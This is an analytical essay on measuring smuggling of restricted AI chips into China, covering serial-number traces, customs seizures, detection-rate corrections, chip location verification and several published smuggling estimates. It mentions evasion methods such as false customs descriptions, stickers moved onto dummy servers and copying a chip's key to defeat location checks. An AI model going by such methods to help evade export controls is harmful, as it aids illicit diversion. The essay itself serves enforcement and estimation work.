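The first months of usable data will come in spring 2027, because the grace period for goods in transit runs into December and data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until about 17 February to get a licence. Thailand has promised to act against companies that re-export advanced chips, so some of the fall in its imports may come from Thai enforcement. BIS will have better data than outsiders because it will receive the monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers. It could use them to subtract sales to these exempt buyers from the customs totals and see how far imports by everyone else had fallen.

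## Tracing seized and discovered chips to their first buyer

Trade statistics can suggest that servers passed through a country, but they don't identify the companies that sent them onward. A server found where export rules prohibit it can help identify one of those companies, because manufacturers give every server a serial number and record which customer received it. Nvidia also gives every AI chip a serial number.

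A trace starts when somebody finds a machine and records its serial number. The manufacturer uses it to identify the first buyer, the delivery date and the destination. Investigators then ask that buyer for invoices and freight papers, which should lead to the next owner. They repeat this with each owner until they learn who sent the machine from a permissive jurisdiction to a restricted one. Public traces of AI chips usually stop at the first buyer, and sometimes identify only that buyer's country.

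### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* says Bloomberg's reporters identified the chips by serial numbers in Chinese documents. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026) reports that the documents listed the numbers because a local company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. Serial numbers help a lender prove which machine it may take if the borrower defaults.

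Three days later Gigabyte said it had matched the numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It described the rack, a GB300 NVL72, as a sample unit. According to The Rakyat Post, Gigabyte had obtained the required export permits, and the customer had signed an agreement not to divert the goods. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai and did not name the customer.

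The trace therefore covers the rack's delivery to a Malaysian customer and its discovery in China, but not how it got from one to the other. *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* identifies the site as the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre with links to Alice Huang, who formerly controlled Megaspeed. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed diverted the rack, and Newsbricks reports that the Malaysian customer is not one of the seven firms Washington blacklisted that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, had argued earlier that such a rack was too big and heavy to smuggle easily. An estimator who left complete racks out of a smuggling model for that reason should now include them.

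The rack provides about 180 H100e of computing power, a tiny fraction of any estimate of the total, but the loan papers may matter more. A complete 72-chip rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million at the maker's price. The loan was about four times that, so other equipment probably secured it too. Reuters found Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million of AI computing equipment, much of it at the same site, that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money. The traced rack would be little more than 1% of that.

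Loan records are a good source of serial numbers because a borrower normally has to describe the machine correctly. But a dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it did not have, using a number copied from somewhere else. Gigabyte's match proves that the number belongs to a real rack, and the evidence that the rack is in Shanghai comes from Bloomberg's reporting.

### What Malaysian customs disclosed

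Malaysian customs officers have found servers before they left the country, but have published much less about them. For the June and October 2026 seizures at Kuala Lumpur's airport, officials disclosed the number of servers, their value, the false description on the papers and the free zone where they were found. They also said that a Malaysian company had facilitated each shipment and that they had called the company in for questioning.

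Malaysian officials withheld the chip model and the names of the origin and destination countries for the October shipment. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers came from "an Asian country" and were bound for "another Asian country". The airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, declined to say more while the investigation continued.

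The servers' values allow a rough guess at their hardware. The 72 servers in June were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $180,000 each. A server with eight H100s costs about $280,000, so these probably held older or fewer chips, unless their value was understated. With eight A100s in each server, the load would be about 180 H100e, and with eight H100s, about 580. The 30 servers in October were worth about $407,000 each, close to the price of a complete system with eight Blackwell chips, and would come to about 600 H100e.

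The seizures add little to the study of routes. They show that the servers passed through Malaysia, but not where they left lawful possession. If a company in Bangkok bought the October servers and flew them through Kuala Lumpur, the first buyer was Thai. A table of routes should list Malaysia as the transit point for the shipment and leave the origin and destination blank.

Aspalila linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. If one arrest or set of papers led customs to the others, an estimator should count these as one discovery. Counting them as five would make Malaysia look like a busier smuggling route than a country where customs found one syndicate with one shipment.

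### Contracts and indictments

Investigators find some chips through purchase records alone. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement contracts dated between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). The buyers were in six cities, from Beijing to Kunming. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

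Here an investigator has to trace the chips backwards, from the user to the importer. The contracts can identify the Chinese supplier, such as Unigroup Guoxin, which sold the industry ministry's institute its four A100s. The investigator would then have to learn who sold the chips to that supplier, and C4ADS's published examples include no serial numbers that would make this easier. The contract date is also a poor guide to when the chips were imported, because a reseller could have sold A100s or A800s in 2025 that it had imported lawfully before the rules covered them. Large commercial data centres don't publish tenders as universities do, which helps explain why the total is so small.

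Indictments give more detail about the middle of the route. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). The charges are allegations, and Lui is presumed innocent.

The indictment alleges that in January 2024 Lui told an associate that a Malaysian company wanted 70 servers. The message came with a form in which the company acknowledged that it could not send them on to restricted destinations, according to STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026). Lui then ordered 27 of them, the $7.6 million consignment that allegedly went through Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese buyer. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* reports that the evidence cited for the last leg is a later email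 to a Malaysian government official.

At that price, the servers probably held eight H100s each, or 216 chips in total. The servers account for 2.5% of the alleged $300 million. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. These payments suggest Malaysia was the main route, but they don't prove that the goods travelled through Malaysia, and the indictment also mentions Singapore.

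| Find | How it came to light | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack in Shanghai | Loan documents | Model, maker, first buyer's country, location | Buyer's name, later sales, border crossing |
| Malaysian seizures | Airport inspections | Number, value, false description | Chip model, origin, destination |
| University purchases | Procurement contracts | User, chip count, price, some suppliers | Serial numbers, importer, date of import |
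| Earthmade shipment | Criminal investigation | Order, date, price, route | Chip model, details of most other shipments |

### Correcting for unequal discovery

Publicly reported seizures and discoveries are a biased sample. Malaysia's permit requirement gives its customs officers a legal reason to stop a server. Singapore does not enforce unilateral American export controls, though Outlook India reports that Singapore police have charged four people and four companies with fraud over claims made to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The same number of smuggled servers would probably lead to more seizures in Malaysia than in Singapore.

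The correction is to divide the traces on each route by that route's chance of discovery. Let t be the number of traces on a route, f the chance that somebody finds a diverted consignment there, and g the chance that investigators can trace it once found. Then

q = f × g

estimated consignments = t ÷ q

share of a route = (t ÷ q) ÷ Σ (t ÷ q)

Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators have traced eight consignments through Malaysia and two through Thailand. By raw count, Malaysia has 80% of the trade. If f is 2% in Malaysia and 1% in Thailand, and g is 50% in Malaysia and 25% in Thailand, the chance of tracing a consignment is 1% through Malaysia and 0.25% through Thailand, a ratio of four to one.

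Malaysia: 8 ÷ 0.01 = 800 consignments

Thailand: 2 ÷ 0.0025 = 800 consignments

The trade splits evenly. The shares depend only on the ratio between the two chances, so chances of 4% and 1% would give the same split but a quarter as many consignments. The method is therefore much better at estimating shares of the trade than its total size.

The shares are also unstable because the counts are small. The next table gives Malaysia's share if its goods are one, two, four or eight times as likely to be traced, and if there had been one or three Thai traces instead of two.

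| Malaysian goods' relative chance of a trace | 1 Thai trace | 2 Thai traces | 3 Thai traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 89% | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 8 | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Without good evidence about the ratio, ten traces therefore show only that Malaysia's share is somewhere between a quarter and nine-tenths. Customs services could provide some of that evidence, since they know how many consignments they open in a free zone and how many pass through. Server makers' records of how often they answer trace requests would help estimate g.

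Chips found inside China can help compare how often airports in different countries catch diverted consignments. The chance that a serial number appears in a Shanghai loan file should not depend much on whether the machine came through Malaysia or Thailand. Suppose that 20 serial numbers from such files lead back to ten buyers in each country, while airports make eight seizures in Malaysia and two in Thailand. Malaysian airports would then be about four times as likely as Thai ones to catch a diverted consignment. This only works if manufacturers answer tracing requests equally well for both countries.

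Dividing the number of traces by q gives an estimate of zero for any route with no traces, even if shipments went undetected. If each consignment has a 1% chance of leading to a trace, 300 consignments would still produce no traces about 5% of the time. An empty row for Indonesia or India would therefore be compatible with a few hundred undetected shipments. Where consignments differ greatly in size, the calculation should count chips instead of cases.

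### Crime guns in the United States

Criminologists and economists have used gun traces of this kind for decades. When American police recover a gun from a crime, they can ask the federal firearms agency, the ATF, to follow its serial number from the manufacturer to the dealer and the first retail buyer. *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2013) used these traces to identify the state each recovered gun came from, and compared the flows between states with the strictness of their gun laws and the distance between them.

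Guns tended to flow from states with weak gun laws to states with strict ones, and the flows were larger between states near each other. In 2009, police in Illinois recovered more than 1,000 guns from neighbouring Indiana, the largest flow between any two states, according to Brown University (2011). The main outside sources of New York's guns were Florida, Georgia and Virginia, which have weak laws but do not border it. Knight also found that crimes were more likely to involve a gun in states exposed to weak gun laws in other states.

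The ATF warns that the guns in its trace data are not a random sample of those criminals use. Police do not trace every gun they recover, and some forces trace far more than others. Traces can fail when a gun is old or the dealer kept poor records. The data also cannot distinguish a trafficked gun from one that was stolen after its lawful owner moved to another state with it.

Comparing sources within one destination removes part of the bias. The same police forces handle guns recovered in New York whether they came from Georgia or Virginia, so if those forces are reluctant to trace guns, both counts fall by the same proportion. The comparison fails if police are more likely to trace guns from some sources than from others, for example because they already suspect certain dealers.

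This is a reason to analyze chips found in China separately from chips seized on the way there. Chips found in China share a destination, like the guns in New York, so they can be used to compare source countries. Seizures are harder to compare because customs services have different laws and budgets. Knight's approach also needs a measure of how many chips each source country had available to send. If buyers in Malaysia imported four times as many AI chips as buyers in Thailand, equal numbers of traces would mean that Thailand's leakage rate was about four times as high as Malaysia's.

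The obstacle is too little data. A single pair of states supplied more than 1,000 traces for one year, while the public traces that connect an AI server in China to a first buyer abroad would fit on a page.

### Where a trace misleads

The diversion may not have happened in the first buyer's country. In the Earthmade case, a serial number would lead to a company in California, although the servers allegedly left their declared route in Malaysia or Singapore. The customer that received Gigabyte's rack might have sold it to a company in a third country that sent it to Shanghai. It is safer to record the first buyer, the last lawful holder and the last port before the restricted jurisdiction separately, and to leave blank any of these that nobody has established.

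As with the university contracts, a trace without a delivery date can identify a seller but does not show that anybody broke a rule. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Reuters found in April 2024 that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro servers through local resellers, but could not determine whether the resellers had bought them before the rules tightened.

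Printed numbers can also identify the wrong machine, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case when stickers were moved onto dummy servers. A journalist working from loan papers cannot check the numbers against the chips' electronics.

Sellers have little reason to name their customers quickly, because doing so may expose them to questions about their own checks, and those with the worst checks have the most to lose. On 30 November Malaysia's trade minister was still urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers. Gigabyte said that American officials had not contacted it and that it believed it had made further, smaller shipments to the same customer after the rack. Nearly a year passed between the sale and the trace, so a list of traces compiled in December 2026 mostly describes the trade of 2025 and earlier.

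Seizures rise and fall with inspection. After customs officers found 72 servers in the free zone in June, they had good reason to inspect more boxes there, so the October seizure is weak evidence that smuggling was growing. If they had found one bad consignment in 200 inspections before June and one in 1,000 afterwards, smuggling might even have shrunk, though that comparison would depend on whether officers chose boxes at random or acted on tips. Smugglers also adapt. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports of chips disguised as tea or toys.

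### Reporting shipments and locations

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if records continued past the first sale. CNAS proposed in June 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. An investigator who found a rack in Shanghai could then start from its last declared owner. A smuggler would not report the final sale, but the last true entry would show where accurate reporting stopped. The records would also include the sale inside Malaysia, which no customs service records. BIS's new monthly reports provide only some of this information because they cover only sales to American-owned buyers.

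A chip that can prove its location would make the search unnecessary. Nvidia's software for this, Fleet Intelligence, uses a digital certificate that the company builds into each data-centre chip during manufacture. The software collects readings such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to a remote server for checking, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

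Network delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that comes back in d milliseconds cannot have come from further than

100 × d kilometres

If a server in Singapore sends a fresh question to a chip and receives the signed answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Hainan, in China's far south, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because congestion can delay a reply from the next building. A smuggler could defeat the check by copying the secret key out of the chip, but not by relaying the question through Malaysia, since the detour only adds time.

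By early December 2026, Congress was close to directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would do this, had won the consent of the last committee chairman it needed to enter the annual defence bill, which was not yet law, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The version that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year after enactment, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

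That version lets the department choose the mechanism, and periodic audits of the buyer's premises would satisfy it. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections need to be random or announced at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can move things beforehand. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case support this objection. The choice matters a great deal for estimates because audits would produce occasional counts, like those at Megaspeed, while location signals could produce a continuous record.

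The industry had long disputed whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips. Nvidia did not comment on that account, but its later actions support it.

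In early November Nvidia required Southeast Asian cloud companies to enrol in its Fleet Intelligence tool if they wanted to be official partners. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by default the tool did not require them to share chip locations with Nvidia or the US government. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits.

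EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system covered more than 100,000 chips at that point. Megaspeed alone had imported more than that. With wider coverage, BIS could measure leakage directly. Suppose 10,000 chips have enrolled and 300 have stopped reporting. Those chips may be broken, switched off or diverted to China, so inspectors check a random 50 of the 300 and find 45 in place. With five of the 50 missing, the estimate is that about 30 of the 300 are gone, or 0.3% of all enrolled chips. Because the sample contains only five missing chips, the true number could easily be half or double that estimate.

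The rate would hold only for companies that enrol. Nvidia's requirement applies to businesses that rent out computing power, so a wholesaler that resells servers does not have to install anything.

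## Scaling up from known cases to a total

Nvidia's location software may eventually show how many chips have gone missing from the companies that enrol. For chips already in China, an estimator has to start from known cases and judge how many others went undetected. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with a two-part model. The diversion side starts from chips that left lawful channels outside China, and the resale side starts from the dealers who sell such chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip must go through both stages, so the two sides should produce roughly the same total.

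### The list of cases

For the diversion side, Epoch AI compiled allegations from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 18,600 | 18,300 |
| Total as published | 157,000 | 282,000 |

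The rows are rounded and don't add up exactly to the published totals. The smallest case involves a college student and six A100s. Supermicro and Megaspeed together make up 89% of the computing power on the list, so the result depends heavily on what happened in those two cases.

Epoch AI discounted the list in two ways. First, it gave the big cases their own ranges, from half to all of the Supermicro servers and from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then applied a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Some doubt about Megaspeed may therefore be counted twice, which would make the total a little too low.

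The last step is to divide the known amount by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has become public. If a quarter has become public, the total is four times the known amount.

### Thousands of random draws

Epoch AI estimated the total with Monte Carlo simulation. With inputs this uncertain, a single calculation from the middle values would give a misleadingly exact answer. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from the range the estimator thinks plausible, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle total, and the 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest and highest 5%.

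Five invented rounds of the diversion side might look like this, with computing power in thousands of H100e:

| Round | Supermicro | Megaspeed | Other cases | Accuracy | Detection rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 75% | 40% | 263 |
| 2 | 120 | 70 | 30 | 85% | 15% | 1,247 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80% | 25% | 576 |
| 4 | 75 | 5 | 30 | 70% | 55% | 140 |
| 5 | 135 | 100 | 30 | 90% | 30% | 795 |

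The median estimate is 576,000 H100e. The round 2 estimate is nine times the round 4 estimate, and the detection rate accounts for more of that difference than all the other inputs combined.

### Redoing the arithmetic by hand

Using the full list, the median accuracy and Epoch AI's median detection rate of 24.5% gives

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 920,000 H100e

The published median for the diversion side is only about 530,000. Most of the difference comes from the ranges for the two big cases. The middle of the Supermicro range is 106,000 H100e and the middle of the Megaspeed range is 55,500. With 30,000 for the other cases, the list shrinks from 282,000 to about 191,000:

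191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 625,000 H100e

The rest of the difference may come from the detection rate. Epoch AI's main text gives it a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a note to the same text says 10% to 60%. Estimators often give such inputs a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Its median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the interval. For 10% and 60% that is 24.5%, exactly the figure in the note. For 10% and 80% it is about 28%, which gives

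191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.283 ≈ 540,000 H100e

That is very close to the published median. The wider interval also reproduces the published 90% interval for the diversion side, 180,000 to 1.6 million, better than the narrower one. So Epoch AI probably ran the model with the 80% limit, although giving Megaspeed less weight would have had a similar effect on the median.

The table below shows the total at several detection rates, before and after the discounts for the two big cases. Both columns include the 80% accuracy factor.

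| Detection rate | All cases at their listed size | With Supermicro and Megaspeed discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

Errors in the rate matter most when the rate is low. Lowering it from 25% to 20% adds about 150,000 H100e to the discounted total, while lowering it from 80% to 75% adds about 13,000.

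### Where the 25% comes from

Epoch AI says that evidence on tax evasion (about 25% detected) and corporate fraud (about 33%) influenced its choice. It considers these crimes a better comparison for chip smuggling than drug smuggling, because chip smuggling also involves financial fraud. Chip smugglers set up companies, sign contracts, take delivery of machines with serial numbers and move money through banks. This leaves records that can reveal earlier shipments when investigators catch a repeat offender. Investigators can learn much less about earlier shipments from a seized load of cocaine.

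The comparison with tax is weaker for the investigators. A tax office receives returns from the people it taxes and can demand their books. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and one for Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit BIS investigations inside China, where the chips end up. BIS's budget for export enforcement was $55 million in 2024, less than half of what CNAS thinks smugglers made from three reported cases.

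Officials' impressions are also a poor guide. In July 2025 Bloomberg spoke to more than a dozen people who had taken part in or knew about US investigations. They believed China had banned chips but knew of no network capable of obtaining 100,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Eight months later, prosecutors described the Supermicro scheme, which by Epoch AI's count involved about 80,000 chips.

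Which cases become known depends partly on luck. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that Taiwanese authorities investigating drug smuggling came across an alleged scheme to export 130 servers with Blackwell chips, 74 of which reached China. The defendants' cases are still before the courts. If the allegation holds, 57% of the servers in the scheme reached China, which is also useful evidence for the case discounts.

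Large schemes probably come to light more often than small ones, so using a single detection rate for all of them can mislead. Suppose investigators and journalists uncover 60% of the trade in schemes the size of Supermicro's or Megaspeed's but only 5% of the rest. The discounted cases then imply about 215,000 H100e in large schemes and 480,000 in small ones, or 695,000 in all. At rates of 80% and 25%, the total would be about 255,000. There is little public evidence for choosing between these pairs of rates, because the public record covers the large schemes more fully.

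Because there are so few large cases, chance can make the estimate wrong even if the assumed exposure rate is right. If there were eight large schemes, each with a 25% chance of exposure, investigators would find two on average. But 37% of the time they would find one or none, and dividing that number by 25% would give an estimate of at most four schemes. Another 11% of the time they would find at least four, which would give an estimate of 16 or more.

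Detection rates also depend on how and when people search. The $13.4 million of shipments that C4ADS found in customs records would be about 400 chips at $35,000 each, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median chip count. Cases from 2025 are still emerging, so a rate that was right in April 2026 is too low for a list compiled in December. Adding new cases to the list without raising the rate would inflate the total.

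The loan filings described earlier could be used to measure the detection rate directly. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation, describes nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Reporters matched serial numbers in central bank filings to records on the websites of Supermicro and Gigabyte. If prosecutors compared those numbers with the servers in their existing cases and 100 of the 400 matched, the detection rate for that group would be 25%. The group is hardly representative, because every company in it has ties to Alice Huang or her family. A random sample of pledged servers from a lender would be better. Even then, an estimator should count consignments instead of machines, because servers that arrived together are likely to be in the same case.

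### Counting dealers in China

The resale side avoids the detection rate by estimating the size of the Chinese market:

chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of chips that go through dealers

Epoch AI took the number of dealers for 2024 from CNAS, with a 90% interval of 38 to 150. The estimate is based on press reports. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

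The estimate of sales per dealer also comes from CNAS, with a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If the number of dealers and sales per dealer are both lognormal, their medians are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips a year. Mean sales are higher, around 2,700 chips, because a few dealers sell far more than the rest.

75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips

75 × 2,700 ≈ 200,000 chips

Which product is closer to the true total depends on whether dealers' sales vary independently or together. If they vary independently, high and low sales cancel out across 75 dealers, and the total will be close to the higher product. Nine times in ten, it would fall within about a quarter of that product, which is far too precise for an estimate based on a few interviews. If the uncertainty is about the whole market, so that all dealers sell more than journalists thought or all sell less, the lower product is the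 better middle value and the range is very wide. Epoch AI combined a random factor shared by all dealers with separate variation for each, which gives a result between these extremes.

Some buyers arrange their own imports instead of going through a dealer whom a journalist could find. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle 82% of the chips, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, because selling them is legal in China and all the diversion cases it knows of went through middlemen. Dividing the two products by 0.82 gives about 145,000 and 245,000 chips. The median for 2024, blended from both sides of the model, is 169,000 chips.

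For 2025, Epoch AI widened its range for the number of dealers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports counted them. It also allowed for much larger sales per dealer during the months when Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China, setting the 99th percentile at 40,000 chips a year. It based this on Gate of the Era, a dealer that sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times. At the $42,000 per chip that Epoch AI's figures imply, that is about 9,600 chips, or 38,000 a year at that rate.

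Dealers also sell to each other. If a third of the chips go from one dealer to another before reaching a user, adding up every dealer's sales overstates the total by a third. Some of the shops that reporters counted may have had no chips to sell. The total could also be too low, because reporters may have missed the largest sellers, who have little need to advertise.

The median estimate for the resale side is 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Comparing that median with the discounted cases implies a detection rate of about 22%, close to the rate on the diversion side. This similarity is weaker support than it would otherwise be because the two sides use many of the same news reports.

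### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI combined the sides by averaging a draw from each, with more weight on the diversion side because its cases have specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blend lies much nearer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower figure has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of high values. Suppose each distribution could give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million with equal probability. Each has a median of 500,000, but the averages of the nine possible pairs have a median of 650,000. A very high draw from one raises the average more than a low draw from the other can lower it.

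Averaging also narrows the interval, so the blend's lower limit is above that of either side. The narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are unrelated. Lognormal curves fitted to the two published ranges, with 60% of the weight on the diversion side and unrelated errors, give a median of about 660,000 and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, which is close to the published result.

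But the errors are probably related, since both sides are too high if journalists exaggerated the trade in 2024. An estimator who doubts that the errors cancel could instead choose one side at random in each round. With the same weights and curves, this gives a median of about 590,000 and an interval of roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million. The median changes little, but the lower limit falls by a third.

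### CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. It also used Monte Carlo simulation, but modelled two smuggling routes instead of scaling up a list of known cases. In one route, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in several countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the order to China. CNAS weighted the routes by how likely it thought each was. Epoch AI gives the 90% interval as 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

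As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers mentioned stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

CNAS bases its figure of around 100,000 for stock in December 2024 on online listings. Only one of the three sites gave stock levels, some listings were probably fake, and two sellers may have been offering the same machines. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

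ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates that smuggling through 2025 totaled 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI dates the estimate to April 2025, but this must be a mistake because the article uses the Supermicro indictment of 19 March 2026. It must have been published between then and 29 April 2026, when Epoch AI cited it, probably in April.

Zakaria's ChinaTalk estimate uses a CNAS figure for 2024 and a simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, so that one case raised the estimate by 30%. The indictment described smuggling that had already happened, and a model of undetected smuggling should have partly allowed for it.

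The table compares the medians. The CNAS figures for 2024 are the ones in Epoch AI's comparison.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in the mix of chips than in their number. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% were H100s or H200s and most of the others were A100s, while CNAS put the H100 and H200 share at about 67%. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 CNAS chips as one H100 equivalent (H100e), which gives a total about 37,000 H100e higher than the CNAS mix would. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's figures average 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies that about 30% were Blackwells.

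The ChinaTalk interval, 193,500 to 1.345 million, comes from adding the lower limits for the two years and adding the upper limits. This is correct only if the errors in the two years are perfectly correlated, so that if the 2024 estimate is too low, the 2025 estimate is equally too low. If the errors were unrelated, the interval would be narrower and the median higher than 452,000.

The three totals are of the same order of magnitude, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result directly, Epoch AI took its dealer numbers and sales per dealer from CNAS, and all three relied on the same few newspaper investigations. If the CNAS ranges for dealers are three times too high, ChinaTalk's total and the resale part of Epoch AI's model are probably also too high. The diversion part of Epoch AI's model is the most independent, but nearly all of it is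 based on two companies.

### The forecasts of 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023) tried to predict the scale of smuggling before much of it had happened. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), they estimated that smugglers could take 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025 if the smugglers aimed for large quantities and faced no new countermeasures. Their 95% interval was 150 to 200,000, and they put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20%.

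CNAS later reused two scenarios from Grunewald and Aird. In one, shell companies smuggle about 1,500 chips, and in the other, cloud companies acting as fronts smuggle 14,000. Grunewald and Aird set their overall estimate below 14,000, partly because they felt that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it looks from outside.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) forecast thousands to tens of thousands of smuggled chips a year if smugglers made a serious effort, but only hundreds, or possibly the low thousands, in 2023. CNAS later restated its forecast for 2024 as a 50% chance of more than 12,500 chips.

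Its own estimate for that year was 11 times as high. Epoch AI's median for 2025, 280,000 chips, is above the top of Grunewald and Aird's interval. These comparisons are only between estimates, but the Supermicro indictment alone suggests that the forecasts were too low. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025 would have held at least 13,000 chips, more than twice the central forecast for the whole year.

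One reason the forecasts were too low is that there were far more chips to divert than expected. CNAS relied on a prediction that the AI chip market would grow by about 30% a year, but the data-centre boom made it grow faster. The top of Grunewald and Aird's range was more accurate as a share of production. It was 200,000 chips, or about 4% of the advanced chips they expected the world to make, and Epoch AI now estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's computing power. For future years, it would probably be safer to forecast the share of output that leaks and multiply it by the latest production figures than to forecast the number of chips directly.

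### The allegation of 240,000 chips

On 10 November 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Alice Huang had helped move about 240,000 restricted chips into China. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO's affair with alleged spy* (2026), a Reuters story, says the report relied on two people who know her. The chips were reportedly H100s, H200s and some A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion in total. Reuters could not verify the report, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia linked Alibaba to Alice Huang* notes that no court has ruled on the alleged conduct. The alleged network centred on Shanghai Century Litong, a Chinese data-centre company with ties to her family.

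If the 240,000 figure is right, this one network moved more than half of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The New York Times found nearly 400 servers in loan filings, which at eight chips each would be about 3,200 chips, or 1.3% of 240,000. The filings cover only equipment pledged for a loan, so the total could still be much larger.

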